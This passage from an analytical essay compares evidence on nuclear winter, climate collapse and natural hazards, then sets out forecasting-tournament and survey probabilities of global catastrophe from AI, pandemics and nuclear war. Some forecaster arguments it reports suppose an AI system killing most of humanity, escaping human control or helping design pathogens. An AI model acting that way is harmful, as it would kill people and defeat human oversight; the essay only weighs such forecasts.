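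Perfect sharing of food after a nuclear war is implausible, but a complete halt to trade for years may be too pessimistic. The model leaves out measures that could save lives, such as growing hardier crops or making food from seaweed and bacteria. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make farming harder. It is therefore unclear whether the death tolls are too high or too low.

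### How much soot would rise

Scientists mainly dispute the first two steps. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two studies of such a war. Mills and colleagues (2014) found severe global cooling, but Reisner and colleagues (2018) did not. The first group came from universities and a civilian research centre, and the second from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

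In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, the Los Alamos team simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier studies, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it. When the team inserted 5 million tonnes directly at higher altitudes, their climate model cooled about as much as earlier ones had. So the two groups largely agree on the effects of soot in the upper atmosphere, but disagree on whether the soot would reach it.

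Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that water vapour releases when it forms clouds, and was too short. The Los Alamos team's *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) defended the simulation's length and wind speed, and added runs with different amounts of fuel. It accepted that no firestorm had formed, and argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built largely of concrete. It also agreed that the heat from clouds needed more research.

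That last concession became more important when Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that moisture greatly affects how high a firestorm's smoke rises, and concluded that dry simulations should not be used to study the question. Air with a relative humidity of about 50% was humid enough for soot to reach the stratosphere, and much of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. This is strong evidence against relying on the Los Alamos result where firestorms form, but it does not show that they would form. The atomic bomb started a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

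The amount of fuel matters just as much. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found no global cooling if fires burned one gram of fuel per square centimetre. With 16 grams and 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Earlier soot studies had assumed 11 tonnes of fuel for each person in a rich country. By that rule, one gram per square centimetre corresponds to about 900 people per square kilometre, as in a thinly built suburb, and 16 grams to about 14,500, as in a crowded city. The choice of targets could therefore determine whether the surface cools. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule for the United States with a map of burnable material in squares 250 metres across, but data this detailed are not available for every likely target.

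The most recent full assessment is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. The committee reviewed every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty grows with each step and is greatest in the fires, their smoke and the way people respond. It set out four war scenarios for future studies to model, the largest with 2,000 warheads. The worst case in the famine modelling assumes more than twice that number. The committee noted that countries would probably use about half of their weapons, although the number could be far higher or lower.

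In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that university researchers have mostly warned of severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the result, because severe cooling would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the country that launched it. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises.

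Any estimate of the risk depends on how much weight it gives the high-soot cases. For a small war in South Asia, it seems reasonable to take seriously both those cases and the possibility that most of the soot stays low in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos result is much less reassuring about a war between the largest nuclear powers, because it concerns 100 small weapons used on cities with a lot of concrete. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations panel is updating the scientific assessment, and Ross expects its report in 2027. If several independent models with realistic moisture and measured fuel still kept most of the soot low, the famine estimates would need to be much lower.

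### What a nuclear war would leave behind

The cooling would be severe but short compared with a thousand years. The fuel study found the effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. A simulation described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* gives about six years. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), a preprint that modelled 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, found long cooling interrupted by a brief warming over land in the first summer. Robock, who reviewed it, wanted a physical explanation for the warming and for the soot's unusually short lifetime, so neither finding is a strong reason for reassurance.

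Some effects would continue after the sky cleared. The National Academies found that the oceans could stay colder for decades, and raised the possibility that spreading ice would reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold for much longer. Damage to the ozone layer would also let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that ozone losses peaked at about 75% worldwide in earlier simulations of the largest war. Soot would shield the ground at first, so the worst exposure would come when survivors were starting to plant again.

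Industry would suffer more lasting harm. The countries attacked in the largest famine case account for roughly three-fifths of the world's manufacturing. Other countries would lose their suppliers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could spread failures through food, water and power systems far from the explosions. But about a billion people would survive the worst famine case. In the model, Australia's wheat does comparatively well and New Zealand suffers less than most countries, though both might receive refugees. Either country could help the rest of the world rebuild if it managed without imported parts.

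Another war could prevent recovery, but wars fought with leftover weapons probably couldn't do so for centuries. Many modern warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years, so they would lose much of their power without industrial maintenance. Survivors would need to rebuild a good deal before they could fight a second large nuclear war. A thousand-year setback would probably require famine and fighting to destroy skills nearly everywhere, as it would after a long blackout. That is more plausible after a nuclear war than after a natural pandemic.

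### How climate change might cause a collapse

The world has warmed by 1.3°C since pre-industrial times, according to *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn* (nuclear-news, 2026), a summary of a United Nations report on snow and ice. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their pledges. Warming could be higher even with the same emissions, because scientists do not know exactly how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide.

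The direct death toll from climate change would be large but spread out. Bressler (2021) estimated that heat and other effects of temperature would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C. This is less than 1% of humanity over eight decades. To kill a tenth of humanity in five years, climate change would have to cause something else to fail, and researchers have proposed several ways this could happen.

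Harvests might fail in several major farming regions at once. Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) studied the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87% of the world's maize exports. The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year is close to zero today, but rises to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. These figures assume that farmers keep growing the same varieties in the same places. They imply dangerous food prices, though the losses would be much smaller than those in the worst nuclear war.

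Extreme heat could make outdoor work deadly in parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf, since sweating cannot cool a person once the air is too hot and humid. Food shortages and migration might then lead to conflict. Specialists surveyed by Mach and colleagues (2019) estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They thought poverty and weak governments mattered more. A climate-related war between nuclear powers would be far more destructive, but most of its damage would come from nuclear weapons, so an estimate should not count it under both climate change and nuclear war.

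Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) estimate that the Greenland ice sheet might pass such a threshold at around 1.5°C of warming but take about 10,000 years to melt. But the Atlantic current that helps warm Europe could collapse within decades. In modelling for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, such a collapse on top of 2.5°C of warming more than halved the land suitable for wheat and maize. A collapse of the current is the most plausible way for climate change to cause a sudden worldwide food crisis, though scientists disagree about how likely it is this century.

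### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that scientists have paid too little attention to outcomes like these. They point out that high warming remains possible, that climate change contributed to past mass extinctions, and that several moderate harms could combine into a disaster, though they do not claim that collapse is likely. They project that with high emissions and population growth, two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from about 30 million today. Those areas include two nuclear-armed countries and several laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study how such pressures interact instead of adding up the damage from each one.

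Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that research already gives too much attention to extreme emissions, which have become less plausible as clean energy has become cheaper. They also warned that overstating the danger could lead to despair or bad policy. Kemp and colleagues answered that a catastrophe might happen without extreme emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected or societies are more fragile. Halstead (2022), in *Climate Change and Longtermism*, is more sceptical about collapse itself, arguing that most farmland would stay usable even under high warming and that progress in agriculture would probably outweigh the losses.

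The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kemp and colleagues make a good case for research, since nobody has examined the combined risks well enough to dismiss them. That gap in research is not evidence that catastrophe is likely, and the critics are right that a plausible chain of disasters still needs some estimate of how likely each step is. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) distinguish collapse in vulnerable regions from collapse everywhere, and describe an outcome between the two, in which some wealthy cities and countries survive while much of the world collapses. The distinction matters here because a thousand-year setback would require collapse everywhere.

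### Slow onset and lasting damage

Under current policies, the world would warm by about 0.2°C a decade, while the largest nuclear war would cool cropland by almost 15°C within two years. The slower pace of warming gives farmers time to switch crops or move production north, and gives plant breeders time to respond. A 30% loss of yield over 75 years is about half a per cent a year, and farmers have often raised yields faster than that. Governments also have time to see what is going wrong and reduce emissions, although they have been slow to do so.

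This makes a sudden worldwide collapse less likely, but gradual damage can still build up until one bad year exposes it. A country might manage higher food prices, rising debt and migration for decades, then fail after two poor harvests. If food reserves kept shrinking and exporters restricted trade after ordinary droughts, that would be a sign that societies were adapting less well than their rising yields suggested.

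Climate change is unusual because its physical effects last longer than a thousand years. Temperatures fall very little in the first centuries after emissions stop. Lasting damage is not enough to cause a setback, though, because survivors would need only a climate in which they could farm and rebuild, even if it differed from today's. A world 3°C warmer would probably still have large areas with such a climate, while one 8 or 10°C warmer might have far fewer.

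Climate change may therefore be more dangerous as an obstacle to recovery than as the cause of a collapse. *Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) considers what would happen if governments cooled the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, without removing the carbon dioxide, and a war or pandemic then stopped the flights that replaced the particles. Decades of masked warming would return within a few years, while survivors were trying to feed themselves. Nobody depends on such a system at present, so the danger depends mostly on choices not yet made.

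### Natural baselines and comparison

Supervolcanic eruptions and large asteroid impacts are rare. Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimate that the largest class of volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years, or a 0.6% chance per century. People survived one such eruption, at Toba in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide strikes about once in 500,000 years. Astronomers have found more than 95% of those near Earth, and none of these is on course to hit Earth this century. A much larger impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 75% of known species, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Both eruptions and impacts could block sunlight and ruin harvests, as nuclear soot might, but nuclear war has no geological record from which to calculate its frequency.

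| Hazard | How many could die | Would industry and food production fail worldwide? | Would the damage last or recur? | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 0.2% of humanity in COVID-19, 1–5.5% in 1918; more is possible | Unlikely, unless most essential workers die or stay at home | Usually over within a few years | Good for frequency up to the scale of 1918, weak beyond it |
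| Engineered pandemic | Unknown, possibly far more than in 1918 | Possible with several pathogens or very high mortality | Usually not, unless attacks continue or the pathogen persists in the environment | Weak, with no deliberate pandemic to study |
| Nuclear war | Tens to hundreds of millions directly, and up to about 5 billion from famine | Plausible after a large war, though some southern countries might keep working | Cooling for roughly 4 to 15 years, with longer effects on oceans and industry | Fairly good on cooling from a given amount of soot, weak on fires and human behaviour |
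| Climate change | Tens of millions over the century; far more if it sets off other disasters | Unlikely to happen suddenly, with severe regional failures more likely | Yes, for centuries or millennia | Good on warming, weak on collapse |
| Supervolcano or large asteroid | Possibly billions through famine | Possible if sunlight falls sharply for several years | Usually years to decades | Good on asteroid frequency, weaker on eruptions and modern societies' response |

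## Reading the forecasters' probabilities side by side

Most of the useful estimates of how likely a catastrophe such as a war or an epidemic is to bring down civilisation come from the Forecasting Research Institute, the American organisation that ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI.

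Neither the tournament nor LEAP's 2026 survey of major risks included a question on how likely climate change is to cause a global catastrophe. The tournament had separate questions on AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and the LEAP survey had questions on AI and on all causes combined. Anyone who ranks climate change against AI has to take the climate figure from another source, and that figure will be based on a different question.

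### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote the work on recovery discussed earlier, interviewed one of the XPT's organisers in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger said his team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

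Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of other teams. Each team wrote a shared summary of its arguments, but everyone kept a personal forecast and could change it at any stage.

It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

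Reciprocal scoring rewards people for thinking carefully about how others see a question, which may go with good judgement. It also rewards knowing the group. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had worked together before. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results, the five best-scoring AI experts put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, while the median for all AI experts was 12%. This difference is only weak evidence because the first group had just five people.

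Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Later results offer little help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

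### The figures for each hazard

The catastrophe figures below give the chance of a global catastrophe from the named cause by the end of 2100. The extinction figures use the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the specialists' disease figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The 2026 figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports LEAP's ninth wave.

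| Hazard | Cause named in the question | Date | Group | Median, catastrophe | Median, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI | October 2022 | About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI, if progress to 2030 is slow | "Directly caused by AI" | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | 2% | – |
| AI, if progress to 2030 is rapid | "Directly caused by AI" | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | 10% | – |
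| Engineered pandemic | A genetically engineered pathogen | Late 2022 | 73 superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | A genetically engineered pathogen | Late 2022 | 7 biorisk experts | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | A pathogen without genetic engineering | Late 2022 | 73 superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Natural pandemic | A pathogen without genetic engineering | Late 2022 | 7 biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% |
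| Nuclear war | One or more "incidents involving nuclear weapons" | October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear war | One or more "incidents involving nuclear weapons" | October 2022 | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | No question | – | – | None | None |
| Any cause | Any | October 2022 | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Any cause | Any | October 2022 | Experts | 20% | 6% |
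| Any cause, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | Any | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | 15% | – |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The ranking of the two hazards therefore depends on the threshold, and a thousand-year setback lies between these two thresholds in severity.

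The experts' figures are harder to compare, because different people judged each hazard. The 12% came from AI experts and the 8% from nuclear experts, so no single panel produced that ranking. Specialists may know more about a hazard, but they may also have chosen their field because they already thought the hazard was dangerous. The nuclear figure can be partly checked against the answers of 45 experts from other fields, whose median was also 8%.

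### What lies behind the nuclear and disease figures

Experts' and superforecasters' probabilities differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction from nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate catastrophically, while others doubted that even a worldwide nuclear war would. The evidence on soot therefore helps in deciding whose figures to prefer. Taking the high-soot cases seriously is a reason to go above the superforecasters' 4%, and new evidence that most smoke stays low in the atmosphere would be a reason to go below it.

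They also disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or listed near misses and guessed how often each might have ended in war. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. A separate survey of 478 American college graduates produced an estimate of 10% by 2100 for a nuclear catastrophe, a little above the nuclear experts' figure.

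The disease figures come from short surveys held before and after the main tournament, with none of its discussion or written arguments. Only seven biorisk experts answered the second survey. The institute left catastrophic pandemics out of the tournament itself because its funders worried that participants might write down dangerous ideas. The "natural" row would also include a virus that leaked from a laboratory, or that someone released on purpose, if nobody had altered its genes.

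In the main tournament, participants discussed pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which is roughly the low estimate of the share killed by the 1918 influenza. Williams reports that teams usually started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year for natural disease. This implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, close to the low end of the range from Marani and colleagues' records. But the median superforecaster gave 3.6% and the median biorisk expert 8.1%, mostly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to prevent a repeat.

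This large reduction doesn't fit easily with the figure for a catastrophe. If the chance of a natural pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is 3.6%, and the chance of one that kills 10% is 1%, then more than a quarter of the pandemics that pass the first threshold would pass the second. No pandemic in Marani and colleagues' four centuries of records passed the second. Perhaps a disease would have to be extraordinary to defeat modern medicine at all, or perhaps people find it hard to tell 1% from 0.1% when they answer quickly. The second explanation seems at least as likely, so the 1% for natural pandemics is one of the weaker figures in the table.

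The split is widest in the engineered row, where the biorisk experts' 1% for extinction is a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%, although the two groups differed by less than a factor of four on catastrophe. Williams says every group in the tournament rated biological risk below AI and nuclear war. But the biorisk experts' 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction, and with seven and thirteen members, the groups are too small to establish the order either way.

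### What lies behind the AI figures

The tournament's participants stopped updating their figures for AI on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of their disagreements were about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, then, evidence that such AI is nearer than people expected in 2022 is a reason to raise their original figure.

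Their written arguments also show why a low probability of extinction is little guide to the probability of a setback. The institute and Hadshar list the difficulty of reaching everyone as a leading argument against extinction. One team pointed to the two million people who live in the Sahara, and others thought that an AI system would have no reason to use resources to hunt down remote villages that posed no threat to it. This is a good argument that some people would survive, but not that they would have power stations. A world in which only remote communities remain is a plausible start to a very long setback.

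Other arguments apply to both outcomes. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Pessimists replied that companies and governments would connect it to those systems for efficiency, and that one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, some concerned and some sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. But the two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were close. Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included both extinction and a fall of at least half in the human population with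 a large drop in wellbeing.

That second outcome resembles the beginning of a thousand-year setback more closely than anything in the tournament. The institute combined it with extinction, so it has no separate probability, and a population that halved might still recover quickly. But the answers suggest that the sceptics' very low figures for this century depend heavily on timing, so their 0.12% doesn't mean they think AI is fundamentally safe.

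Even careful comparisons with other AI estimates can go wrong. The institute's write-up lists Carlsmith's 14% for 2070 beside the superforecasters' 2.13% as estimates of catastrophe, but Carlsmith's figure is for a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without killing close to a tenth of humanity. The same table includes Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, which is one 20,000th of Ord's estimate for the same outcome and date.

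### Finding a figure for climate change

Subtracting the medians for other causes from the median for any cause gives no usable climate estimate for either group, because medians from different questions need not add up and some disasters have more than one cause. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, both kinds of pathogen and natural events such as asteroid impacts add up to about 8%, and their median for any cause is about 9%, which would leave 1% for climate change and everything else. The experts' medians for AI, nuclear war and pathogens already add up to nearly 24%, which is more than their 20% for any cause, so the same subtraction would put climate change below zero.

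Ord's table in *The precipice* does include climate change. It gives his probabilities of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years of 2020.

| Hazard | Ord's probability |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others not shown | 1 in 6 |

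Ord considered all the hazards together and used one definition, so his table is more consistent than one that combines estimates from different expert panels. But it is one philosopher's judgement, and Karger points out that Ord knows less about some of these fields than specialists do. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the climate outlook had improved since 2020 and that the nuclear danger had grown, but he did not publish a new table.

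Ord gives climate change and nuclear war equal chances of causing permanent ruin, but this doesn't mean they are equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, as the tournament's question requires. A nuclear war could easily kill that many people without causing permanent ruin, while climate change does most of its harm too slowly to meet the five-year limit. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from Ord's figures that the superforecasters' 4% chance for nuclear war also applies to climate change.

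Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, comes closer to the right question. In its series on global catastrophes, forecasters first estimate the chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. They then estimate the chance that each of several causes would be responsible if this happened, including climate change or an attempt to engineer the climate. Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of such a fall from each cause.

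The institute and Hadshar quote Metaculus probabilities of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95%. These date from around the time of the tournament. Metaculus members revise their forecasts continually, so a comparison should use climate and AI values from the same day. The series also has no financial incentive or long-run check comparable to the tournament's, and most of its forecasters are not specialists in climate or nuclear war.

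Sandberg and Bostrom also left out climate change when they surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. The median participant estimated that, by 2100, superintelligent AI had a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people and a 5% chance of causing extinction. The figures were 10% and 1% for nuclear war, and 10% and 2% for an engineered pandemic.

The participants answered quickly and were not a representative sample of experts, so the survey is mainly of historical interest. They appear to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone, so there would be no survivors to spend thousands of years rebuilding. The superforecasters of 2022 considered survivors much more plausible, since their median probability for extinction was less than a fifth of their median for catastrophe.

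None of this produces a climate median comparable with the others. The climate cell could reasonably stay empty or hold a personal estimate based on the evidence about warming and food, but treating it as zero would be worse than either. Leaving it empty is more honest in a table of forecasts, although deciding where to spend money would still require some number.

### What LEAP's 2026 survey adds

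The institute ran LEAP's ninth wave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked participants to imagine two worlds in 2030. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
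|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve for the years to 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written answers that this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

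In the slow column, AI is still limited in 2030 but does not necessarily stay limited until 2100. Part of the 2% may come from powerful systems that arrive in the 2040s or later, so it does not measure the risk from AI that remains a mere assistant.

To get a single figure, a reader has to estimate how likely each world is. If these were the only two and the rapid one had a 25% chance, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the rapid one had a 50% chance, the risk would be 6%. Quoting 10% alone treats rapid progress as certain, and is probably the most common way to exaggerate LEAP's result. The tournament's AI experts gave a slightly higher figure, 12%, in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The panels contain different people, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried.

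In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute reports that experts attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. It calculated these shares by dividing each respondent's AI figure by the same person's total and taking the median of those ratios, rather than by dividing one median by another.

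The two methods can give very different answers. Imagine three experts:

| | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Second expert | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Third expert | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Dividing the medians gives 20%, but the median expert's share is 50%. In LEAP's rapid world, the two methods happen to agree, since 10% is two-thirds of 15%. For the slow world, it would be wrong to divide 2% by 30% and conclude that experts expect a total risk of 6.7%.

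The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives catastrophe medians for experts only, so it has no 2026 superforecaster figure to compare with the 2.13% from 2022. That is a serious gap, because superforecasters were much less worried about AI than experts were in the earlier tournament. The summary does report both groups' forecasts for a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this, with a median of 70% against 62%, while the public gave 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

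The forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and less often transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, so agreement about the smaller event is almost no evidence about the larger one.

Other answers concern whether governments would react in time. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments can move quickly once they are worried.

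The survey also covered serious harms that would not set civilisation back. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The same experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow.

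### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers can reach many more people than forecasting panels, but their questions are vaguer. The best known come from the research project AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite on the pace of progress. In that survey, AI Impacts asked about human extinction *or* a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so the answers can include futures that are not setbacks.

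AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the question. Those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause the outcome gave a median of 5%. Those asked how likely it was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%. The second scenario is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore reflect only the wording.

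AI Impacts published a further survey in September 2026, and rough summaries of its results have already reached the public. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, described the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". TVW does not say which survey or question he meant. If he meant the 2023 question with a 10% median, "kills us all" is too strong, because that question also covered disempowerment. Quoting the original question is safer than quoting a summary of the answer.

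Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, asking them how plausible a major risk from AI was instead of asking for a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% ruled it out. The 30.4% is a share of researchers, not a probability of disaster, since someone could find a major risk very plausible and still think that it will probably come to nothing. Asked about AI's long-run effect on humanity, 48.5% expected it to be good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

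Most respondents worried more about how people would use AI than about losing control of it. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping that development. These are opinions about policy, and a researcher who sees only a small chance of a very large loss might hold them.

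Small surveys can still show how widely experts disagree. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number. A median would leave out this third group because they gave no estimate.

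### Counting one disaster under two causes

If a group used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, the event could reasonably count under the tournament's question about AI, its question about engineered pathogens, or both. The participants seem to have been unsure how to classify such events. Teams listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, while some of those forecasting nuclear risk wondered how advanced AI would affect it. Williams suggests that the biorisk experts may have been thinking partly of pathogens that an AI system releases.

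The choice can reverse a ranking. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 contain exactly one global catastrophe each:

| What happens | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 30 |
| Nuclear war that AI helps to cause | 10 |
| Engineered epidemic without AI | 15 |
| Engineered epidemic designed with AI | 20 |
| AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons or disease | 25 |

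The same 100 catastrophes then give three different rankings or totals:

| Rule for counting | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100 |
| Under AI whenever AI plays a part | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| Under every cause involved | 55 | 40 | 35 | 130 |

AI ranks last under the first rule and first under the other two, although the third rule's total includes 30 catastrophes twice. Each rule is useful for some purpose. People who plan hospitals or food reserves need the first, because a virus does the same harm whoever designed it, while AI regulators need to know how many of these disasters would not happen without AI.

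Even the second rule overstates that number, because some attackers who used AI would have succeeded without it. As with nuclear war, the fairer measure is the risk that AI adds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* applies this approach to smaller epidemics. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology. On those figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points. Listing the full 1.5% under both AI and disease would count every epidemic twice.

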